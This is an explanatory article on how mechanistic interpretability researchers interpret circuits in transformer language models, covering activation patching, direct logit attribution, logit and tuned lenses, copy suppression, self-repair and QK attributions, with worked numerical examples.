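# From Circuits to Explanations: How Mechanisms Found Inside Language Models Are Interpreted

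## What remains to be explained once a circuit has been found?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of the field works with circuits, which are subgraphs of a network's computation that each account for a particular behaviour, such as completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Circuit discovery finds which components belong to the circuit. Circuit interpretation then works out what each component does, how the components combine, and what procedure they carry out together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation, and treats every description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

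### How a transformer predicts the next token

Large language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) set out the terms that most circuit research uses to describe them. An embedding matrix $W_E$ first turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The stream then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Every layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. After the last block, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into logits,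 one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

Since layers only ever add, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{(attention head outputs)} + \sum \text{(MLP outputs)}, \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,x_{\text{final}}$$

This leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative, so a component near the end can read what a component near the beginning wrote dozens of layers earlier.

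Attention heads move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work independently and in parallel. A head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position $j$, mixes the values into $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and writes $W_O r_i$ into the stream at position $i$. The weight $A_{ij}$ is how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$, and the weights are calculated separately, as $A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$. Elhage and colleagues highlighted this separation. The product $W_Q^T W_K$, the core of the QK circuit, determines where a head attends, while $W_O W_V$, the core of the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there and writes.

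MLP layers process each position separately. They pass the residual stream through neurons that apply a nonlinear function, typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A transformer with no layers would compute only $W_U W_E$, so it could only predict the next token from the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"). Any use of earlier context therefore depends on attention heads, usually together with MLP layers.

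### How researchers locate a circuit

The standard tool is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single MLP layer, with the saved Louvre value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the model the landmark affects the output.

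The choice of the other prompt determines what the map can show. If the saved values had come from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching would have found where the model represents the language. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that process information about the two politicians, but misses any that only represent that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

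Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt, so resample ablation is a kind of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend using values from another prompt. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, and values from a real prompt tend to keep the model closer to its usual states.

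Patching results are easy to over-interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where this rule fails. Suppose component C needs correct input from both A and B. Restoring A alone in a run on the wrong prompt changes nothing because B is still wrong, even though A belongs to the circuit. Damaging A in a run on the right prompt would reveal its role. But if either A or B is enough for C, damaging A has no effect, and A looks irrelevant. Real models contain such redundancy. Researchers have found backup heads that take over when they ablate the head that normally does the job. The backup heads compensate only partly, by about 70 per cent in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so the original head's effect is usually still detectable.

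Software can run these experiments in bulk. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presented ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. It replaces each connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's output distribution shifts by less than a set threshold. On the task with the years of a war, in the 2019 model GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found.

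A circuit identifies components and the connections between them, but not what each component does. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and patching identifies the embeddings of the two words, a head L0H0 and a neuron L1N42, with arrows between them. The explanation is that L0H0 attends to the preceding token and copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where L1N42 responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". A researcher could not work this out from the list of components and connections alone. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave an explanation of this kind for the war prompt, identifying early components that respond to the "17" and later ones that raise the logits of years above it. Conmy and colleagues leave such work to the researcher once the algorithm has finished. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat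 Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows the manual and automated workflows side by side. Manual discovery includes a step called "interpret component role", while the automated version goes straight from scoring and selecting connections to evaluating the subgraph.

### What counts as a part

The parts described so far have been heads, layers and neurons. These are components of the network's architecture, but they are often poor units for an explanation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image-recognition network InceptionV1 and found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found a neuron that detects cars by the presence of windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, in which a network represents more properties in a layer than the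 layer has neurons. This causes few problems for the network as long as the properties seldom occur together, but it makes the network much harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

Researchers would like to analyze models in terms of features rather than neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they take to stand for one property of the input or output. A direction can run across many neurons, and a space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to each other but vastly more that are nearly so, which makes superposition possible. Sharkey and colleagues note, however, that features have no satisfactory formal definition and that some properties in language models do not correspond to single directions.

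Researchers usually find features with sparse autoencoders, which are small two-layer networks trained on a model's activations. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. Researchers hope that each entry in the list will correspond to one property. An early success came in October 2023, when researchers extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, according to Anthropic's series of web articles, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. But the reconstructions are imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The features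 also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained only on general web text mostly lacked good features for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat transcripts had them.

A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a small number of active features. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one point. This lets researchers calculate how features in one layer influence features in a later one. Attribution graphs, which trace the path from a single prompt to the model's answer, depend on this calculation. However, a transcoder may closely match the MLP layer's output without computing it in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues raise a related objection to the whole family of methods, which is that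 features are directions in the activations, while the mechanisms that act on those directions lie in the weights.

### The questions an interpretation has to answer

Once the parts of a circuit have been provisionally identified, researchers still have to explain what each part reads and what it writes. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what causes a component to activate from descriptions of what follows when it does, and prefer to have both. A neuron that fires on the names of cities might raise the logits of country names or suppress a repeated word, and a list of the texts on which it fires would not show which.

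Researchers must also explain how the parts of a circuit work together. Heimersheim and Nanda give the case of a component A that affects the output C while a third component, B, also matters. B may relay A's signal, or A may act on C directly while B reads from A and boosts or damps the effect. Ordinary patching gives the same result for both arrangements, so telling them apart requires an experiment on the individual connections. A broader question is whether the circuit's steps add up to a procedure that a person could write down. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask this in *ADAG*, and also ask whether the circuit supports any generalisation about other outputs.

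Explaining a behaviour requires a claim about every prompt of a kind, including prompts nobody has tried, whereas explaining one prompt only accounts for why the model produced a particular token there. Researchers use a dataset to move from one prompt to a behaviour, because a task such as addition is a human concept that they can specify only through examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this step assumes a single mechanism handles everything the researcher has grouped together. Patching cannot establish that this assumption holds across the whole behaviour, because its results apply only to the prompts used. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that replacing the examples with others that have the same meaning can yield a substantially different subgraph as the circuit.

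Different subgraphs may implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task, with common and rare tokens, and obtained 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and the task was narrow, but the result is still evidence against inferring an explanation directly from a list of a circuit's parts.

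An explanation can still convince people and be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They describe a system with an added component that is trained on human-written reasons to write a reason for each decision. Its reasons will tend to sound right because the training rewards that, but nothing guarantees that they match how the system reached the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

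People can make the same mistake when interpreting circuits. A person might do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by carrying digits, but a small transformer that learned the task used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only after analyzing the model's internals. Labels such as "adds the units" and "carries the one" would have been readable but false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about systems that describe a model's activations in sentences. It argues that a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may be plausible without being faithful, and that it needs a check that could refute it. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, the paper treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and later researchers have proposed scores for it.

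### From *Zoom In* to 2026

Olah and colleagues set a high standard of evidence in early circuits research. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across models. They gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They generated images that excite the neurons, looked at the photographs that do so, drew artificial curves, and rotated the images, finding that as one neuron stopped responding, its neighbour started. They worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, and checked that later neurons use the signal as expected. Finally, they built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They conceded that even this evidence did not rule out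 the neurons also responding to some other, rare stimulus.

Elhage and colleagues carried the aim over to language models, comparing it to a programmer's attempt to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They studied only transformers with at most two layers and left out MLP layers, which they had had much less success in understanding. Meanwhile, the meaning of "circuit" was changing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces the shift from the definition in *Zoom In*, a set of features and the weighted connections between them, to a looser one that covers any collection of network components with some of their connections. The looser definition made automation easier, but a circuit made of heads and MLP layers has yet to be interpreted, whereas much of the interpretation was already done for a circuit made of features that someone had understood.

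By 2026 researchers were complaining about the gap between finding a circuit and explaining it. Arora and colleagues wrote that all earlier circuit tracing had relied on "ad-hoc human interpretation" of each feature's role, in which a researcher looks through texts on which the feature is active, perhaps runs a few interventions, and settles on a label. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the interpretation step subjective and hard to scale, and adds that most methods that search for whole circuits by optimisation model which components matter but not how they contribute. Both papers offer an automated substitute, so they have some reason to stress the problem. But Conmy and colleagues, who worked on circuit discovery, had already separated the two tasks in 2023, when they wrote that functional interpretation still had to be automated. Tools that label single neurons automatically appeared that year,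 using one language model to propose a description and another to score it. These tools did not describe the neuron's role in a circuit.

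## What does each component contribute to the output?

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can divide the difference between two answers' final logits into a contribution from each component. This method, called direct logit attribution, is a natural first step in explaining a circuit because it needs only one run of the model and no intervention.

### Dividing a logit difference

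The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised final vector. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the rows for two possible answers, and let $c_i$ be the output of component $i$ at the last position, counting the embedding as a component. The amount that component $i$ adds to A's lead over B is

$$\text{contribution}_i = \frac{(u_A - u_B)^\top G\, c_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{\text{final},k}^2}$$

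where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the stream and $G$ is a diagonal matrix of learned scale factors. Dividing by $\sigma$ and multiplying by $G$ is the normalisation step known as RMSNorm. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean, but that is a linear step and causes no difficulty. The scale $\sigma$ does, because it depends on all the components at once. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, therefore freeze it at the value it took when the model processed the prompt. The contributions then add up to the model's actual logit difference, apart from any constant bias terms.

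Researchers compare the logits of two answers because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To study a single token, they instead subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from its logit.

In an invented model, the residual stream has two dimensions, $G$ is the identity, and $u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}} = (2, -1)$. Three components write to the last position of "The Colosseum is in". Their outputs add up to $(7, 1)$, so $\sigma = \sqrt{(49 + 1)/2} = 5$.

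| Component | Output | Dot product with (2, −1) | Contribution to Rome's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Attention head | (7, −1) | 15 | 3.0 |
| MLP layer | (−1, 1) | −3 | −0.6 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 13 | 2.6 |

A lead of 2.6 logits makes "Rome" about 13 times as likely as "Paris". The head adds more than 2.6 logits to the lead, and the MLP layer subtracts some of that.

An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so researchers can split the head's contribution by position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this for every head, then adds up the terms to compare how strongly two stretches of the prompt push the model towards its next token.

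A logit difference does not show which of the two logits moved. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined prompts in which a false statement competes with a fact the model has learned. Two heads strongly shifted the logit difference towards the fact. They attended to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its logit more than any other head in the network did, but neither raised the true answer's logit much.

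*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found similar suppression in a model that places digits in a Sudoku grid. Some heads each cover one part of the grid, such as a row or a box, and lower the logits of digits already there. Mean ablation supported this reading. For a head covering columns 4 to 6, it gave a suppression gap of 1.43 logits in those columns and −0.17 in a control.

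### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole residual stream after a given layer. It skips the remaining layers, passes the vector through the final normalisation and unembedding, and ranks the tokens. Researchers usually display the results as a grid of layers and positions with the top token in each cell. In the invented example, Rome would lead by 1.0 after the embedding, 2.8 after the head and 2.6 at the end. These leads are not running totals of the table's last column, because the lens normalises each intermediate vector by its own size.

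The logit lens, introduced in 2020, gave predictions that seemed sensible for intermediate layers of GPT-2, but it often produces gibberish in early layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the vector at layer 2, for example, may hold information about word positions in directions that the unembedding matrix does not read. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top tokens in early layers were mostly not among the thousand most frequent tokens. A lens that picked tokens almost at random would give much the same result, since nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside that thousand.

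Belrose and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed to find plausible predictions in BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One problem is that a model may represent the same feature differently from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for this by training a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, which convert that layer's state into the last layer's format. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, where the logit lens gave none.

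Researchers train these translators to match the model's final output, so an early prediction might come from the translator rather than the layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested for this bias and concluded that the tuned lens's readings did reflect information in the early layers. Still, both lenses show only what can be decoded from a state. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may overwrite the token ranked first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

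### What a head writes when it attends to a token

Direct logit attribution measures what a head wrote on one prompt, whereas its OV circuit shows what it would write for any token. If a head puts all its attention on a token with embedding $e$, it adds $W_O W_V e$ to the stream. Applying the unembedding matrix gives the effect on the logits, and repeating this for every token gives

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

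This matrix has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Column $i$ shows how attending to token $i$ changes each logit, ignoring normalisation. A head with large positive values on the diagonal copies tokens, so attending to "love" raises the logit of "love". A head with negative values on the diagonal suppresses the tokens it attends to. If the largest values are off the diagonal, the head transforms its input, perhaps raising the logit of "France" when it attends to "Paris".

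In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used this analysis to explain why L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small, had consistently lowered the correct answer's logit in earlier studies of narrow tasks. They showed that the head mainly prevents naive copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word already in the context. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

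The weights supported this account. The researchers replaced the raw embedding with the output of the first MLP layer, which serves as the model's effective embedding. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative values in its column. On real web text, in 78.24 per cent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends, also matched the account.

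They then tested how much of the head's behaviour the account explained by removing everything the account didn't describe. They kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of that output that lowered each token's own logit. They scored the result by how closely the model's output distribution matched the original, with 0 per cent for removing the head's direct effect and 100 per cent for a perfect match. The reduced head scored 76.9 per cent. Restricting only what the head wrote gave 81.1 per cent and restricting only where it attended gave 95.2 per cent, so most of the unexplained behaviour concerned what the head wrote.

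McDougall and colleagues believed this was the most comprehensive account yet of one component's role in a language model. The account did not explain when the head would suppress a token or how strongly. The head was also a favourable case, because most of its effect on the model's loss came from its direct effect on the logits, which this kind of analysis can detect.

### Finding heads that retrieve without copying

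A copying or suppressing head acts on the token it attends to. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looks for retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long prompt, that attend to one token and write another. The standard way to find retrieval heads is to hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long text and ask about it. A head gets credit if the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model generates. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower, gets no credit.

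Their method, LOCOS, scores what the head writes. When the model generates a correct answer token $y$, position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

through a given head, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ the value vector. This is direct logit attribution for a single head and source position, without the normalisation. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the average for a stretch of the same length elsewhere. In an illustration with made-up numbers, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 between them, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head scores 4.47 for that step, and its final score is the average over all such steps.

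Gema and colleagues tested six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They ablated the highest-scoring heads by giving each an average query vector, which made it attend roughly evenly to everything. They then asked the models 800 new questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark whose answers cannot be found by matching words. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating the 50 heads that the standard test ranked highest reduced it to 0.292. Ablating random heads had little effect. LOCOS ablation also brought the score close to zero in the other models, except Qwen3-32B, where it fell to about 0.1. The models could still recall facts and do simple arithmetic after the ablation.

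LOCOS differs from the standard test both in looking at what a head writes and in how it compares the needle with the rest of the text, so these results alone don't show that looking at what a head writes helps. To separate the two, Gema and colleagues ran a version that kept the comparison but used only the attention weights. With 50 heads ablated, this version left Qwen3-8B at 0.148 and Qwen3-32B at 0.346, while LOCOS left them at 0.000 and 0.077. The two versions performed about equally on two other models, and on Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version did more damage at 20 and 50 heads. Including the written output made the method more reliable across models, but did not improve it on every one.

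LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them should lower it. As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer from outside the needle. This did little harm. But a head that lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle also gets a negative score, so the control may have included heads whose removal would help the model. Results on other benchmarks are more mixed. With 50 LOCOS heads ablated, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, fell from 0.55 to 0.08. Across six models and two such benchmarks, however, ablating LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in only six of the twelve cases.

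### Effects that pass through other components

All these calculations measure only a component's direct effect, which is what it writes directly towards the output. McGrath and colleagues distinguish this from the total effect and the indirect effect. The total effect is the change in the output when someone replaces a component's value and lets the change carry through the rest of the model. The indirect effect is the change that reaches the output through later components while the component's own direct contribution is held at its original value. A head that writes at an earlier position has no direct effect on the final prediction, because a later head must first move its information to the last position.

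*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics. Late attention heads in a Gemma model contributed nothing directly to the written sign's lead over the opposite sign. Ablating these heads still changed that lead on one of the two kinds of problem, because they acted through later MLP layers.

The omission also makes late layers look more important than they are. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared the two halves of one model. The later half received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing its 16 most credited components changed 32 per cent of predictions, while removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29 per cent. Credit also depends on what is counted as one component. Counting each attention head as one component, instead of counting its 64 channels separately, raised attention's apparent share of the credit by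 two thirds.

LOCOS has the same weakness. Only two of its top heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were among the top ten that activation patching found. A tuned lens can correct for some of what later layers do, and on Gemma-3-27B it raised the ranking of two heads at layer 11 that the direct score had ranked too low. But Gema and colleagues note that no linear correction can detect a head whose output points towards the answer only after an MLP layer has transformed it.

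### When later components compensate

Ablation measures a layer's total effect, which can understate the layer's contribution because later layers may compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most prompts and layers, removing a layer had a smaller effect than its direct contribution, even though later layers also lost an input. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

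Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the model's favoured token, but they lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. Together the two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit in the middle layers. Chinchilla had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and that earlier researchers had suggested as the cause of such backups.

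Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it costs only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text and found self-repair throughout. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

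Some of this compensation comes from normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller $\sigma$ and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of the correct token's logit of 15, and the smaller $\sigma$ multiplies the remaining 14.5 by 1.02. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, and treated the figure as a rough indication. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it holds $\sigma$ fixed.

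Another part comes from neurons that cancel what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined, though which neuron did this varied from prompt to prompt.

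Copy suppression explains part of self-repair, in which a model's remaining components compensate for ablated ones. McDougall and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "John" after "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary handed some milk to". With no copied name to suppress, L10H7 and a similar head stopped lowering the right name's score, which accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair on the task. Other heads, which had contributed little before, began to promote the name.

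Rushing and Nanda question whether a head has a single "true effect" if other components fully compensate for its removal. They think self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery, because it is usually incomplete and researchers only need to know whether a component belongs in the circuit. Explaining what the component contributes requires more than knowing that it belongs. Direct logit attribution avoids self-repair because it doesn't remove any components. But if a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron always cancels 0.7 of that, the method still attributes the full 1.0 to the head.

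### Tracing indirect contributions from a single run

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, try to include indirect contributions without intervention. Their method, UNPACK, starts with each component's direct contribution to the target token and works backwards, passing credit to the earlier components that made the contribution possible.

Recursive attribution divides an attention head's credit among the attended positions, then among the components that wrote there. The fullest versions trace credit through the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it moves. UNPACK treats an MLP layer similarly, with a neuron's incoming weights as a key and its outgoing weights as a value. It divides the credit among the neurons, then among the earlier components that activated them. The process repeats until the credit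 reaches the token embeddings, where the total at each position shows how much that token of the prompt contributed.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 sentences like the one about John and Mary. In GPT-2 small, the best version of the method gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 per cent of them. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it did so on every prompt. They also traced credit for the wrong name, which appears twice. The second mention, which triggers the mechanism that suppresses that name, received 7.3 points, against 22.2 for the first. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name in the same position received 23.9 points for its own logit. A method that only matched the target to identical words in the prompt would not separate the two mentions this way.

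The results depend heavily on the rules for dividing credit. Six versions of UNPACK ranked the correct name first on between 1 and 97 per cent of the sentences. Much of the variation came from credit that accumulated on the marker at the start of the text. With that marker excluded, the three versions that followed queries, keys and values all reached at least 98 per cent, while those that followed only keys reached 38 to 58 per cent. Chen and colleagues chose which version to use on the Pythia models based on results from the same task in GPT-2, where researchers already knew the circuit.

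They also found that early heads and MLP layers get large scores simply because many paths run through them. The expected connections stood out when the researchers looked separately at queries, keys or values, but that requires knowing beforehand which to examine. Since UNPACK divides up a computation that has already happened, it cannot predict what the model would do without one of those components.

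## Why does an attention head attend where it does?

An attention pattern shows how strongly a head attends from one token to another, but not which properties of the two tokens caused this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Some of the model's heads attend from the last "Aunt" back to "Sally". These heads might respond to any name, to the names of relatives, or to whatever word followed "Aunt" before. All three explanations fit the pattern on this prompt, but they predict different behaviour on a prompt with several names. To choose between them, researchers have to analyse the heads' QK circuits.

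### The attention score as a sum over feature pairs

Before the softmax, a head assigns a score to each pair of positions. Let $x_q$ be the residual vector at the position that attends (the query side) and $x_k$ the vector at the position it may attend to (the key side). The score is

$$s = \frac{(W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

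where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. This is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. If both vectors are sums, the score multiplies out like $(a+b)(c+d) = ac + ad + bc + bd$.

A sparse autoencoder provides such sums. It writes $x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i + b + e_q$ and $x_k = \sum_j a'_j f_j + b + e_k$, where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are activations, $b$ is a constant bias vector and the $e$ terms are reconstruction errors. Substituting these gives

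$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big(\sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j + \sum_i a_i\, f_i^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_j a'_j\, b^\top W_{QK} f_j + b^\top W_{QK}\, b\Big) + \text{error terms}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls the double sum the most interesting part. The number $f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$ depends only on the model's weights and the feature directions. It measures how strongly the head would favour a token with feature $j$ when feature $i$ is active at the query. The activations determine how much it contributes on a particular prompt. As with direct logit attribution, the calculation treats the normalisation step as linear.

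Suppose a model reads "Marie lives in Lyon and Paul lives in Oslo. Marie lives in", and one head attends from the last token to "Lyon". Two features are active at each of these two tokens, and their activations are in brackets. The third number in each product is the weight for that pair of features, already divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

| Query side | Key side: "Marie's home" (2) | Key side: "place name" (1) |
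|---|---|---|
| "about Marie" (2) | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "place name comes next" (3) | 3 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.6 | 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4 |

The four terms add up to a score of 4.0. At "Oslo" only the "place name" feature is active, so the score there is 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6. The softmax turns the difference of 1.4 into a ratio of $e^{1.4}$, so the head attends to "Lyon" about four times as strongly as to "Oslo". The largest term, 2.4, explains why the head attends more to a city than to a word such as "and". That term is the same for both cities, so the difference between them comes entirely from the column for "Marie's home".

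### QK attributions and head loadings

Attribution graphs originally treated attention patterns as constants, so they showed that information had moved from "Sally" to the final token without explaining why. Some newer work still holds the patterns fixed, including *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator and leaves the decomposition of attention probabilities to future research. Kamath and colleagues addressed this omission for Claude 3.5 Haiku by computing all the terms of the expansion, which they call QK attributions. They sort the terms by size and list the labeled query-side and key-side features side by side.

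Researchers also need to know which head's list to read. An edge in an attribution graph joins a feature at one position to a feature at another, and any of several heads may have carried the information. If the two features are many layers apart, a chain of heads may have carried it, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer, and head $h$ contributes

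$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

to it. Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the source and target features, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. Having found the heads with the largest loadings on an edge, a researcher reads their QK attributions for those two positions. The drawback of this design is that influence through MLP layers is no longer linear, as it was with transcoders, so part of the graph may hold only for the prompt in question.

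On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the last token. Their attributions show that they attended to "Sally" both as a name and, more specifically, as the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had earlier moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", mainly because "first name" features on the query side matched features for a title before a name on the key side. Together these heads perform induction, in which the model predicts that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before.

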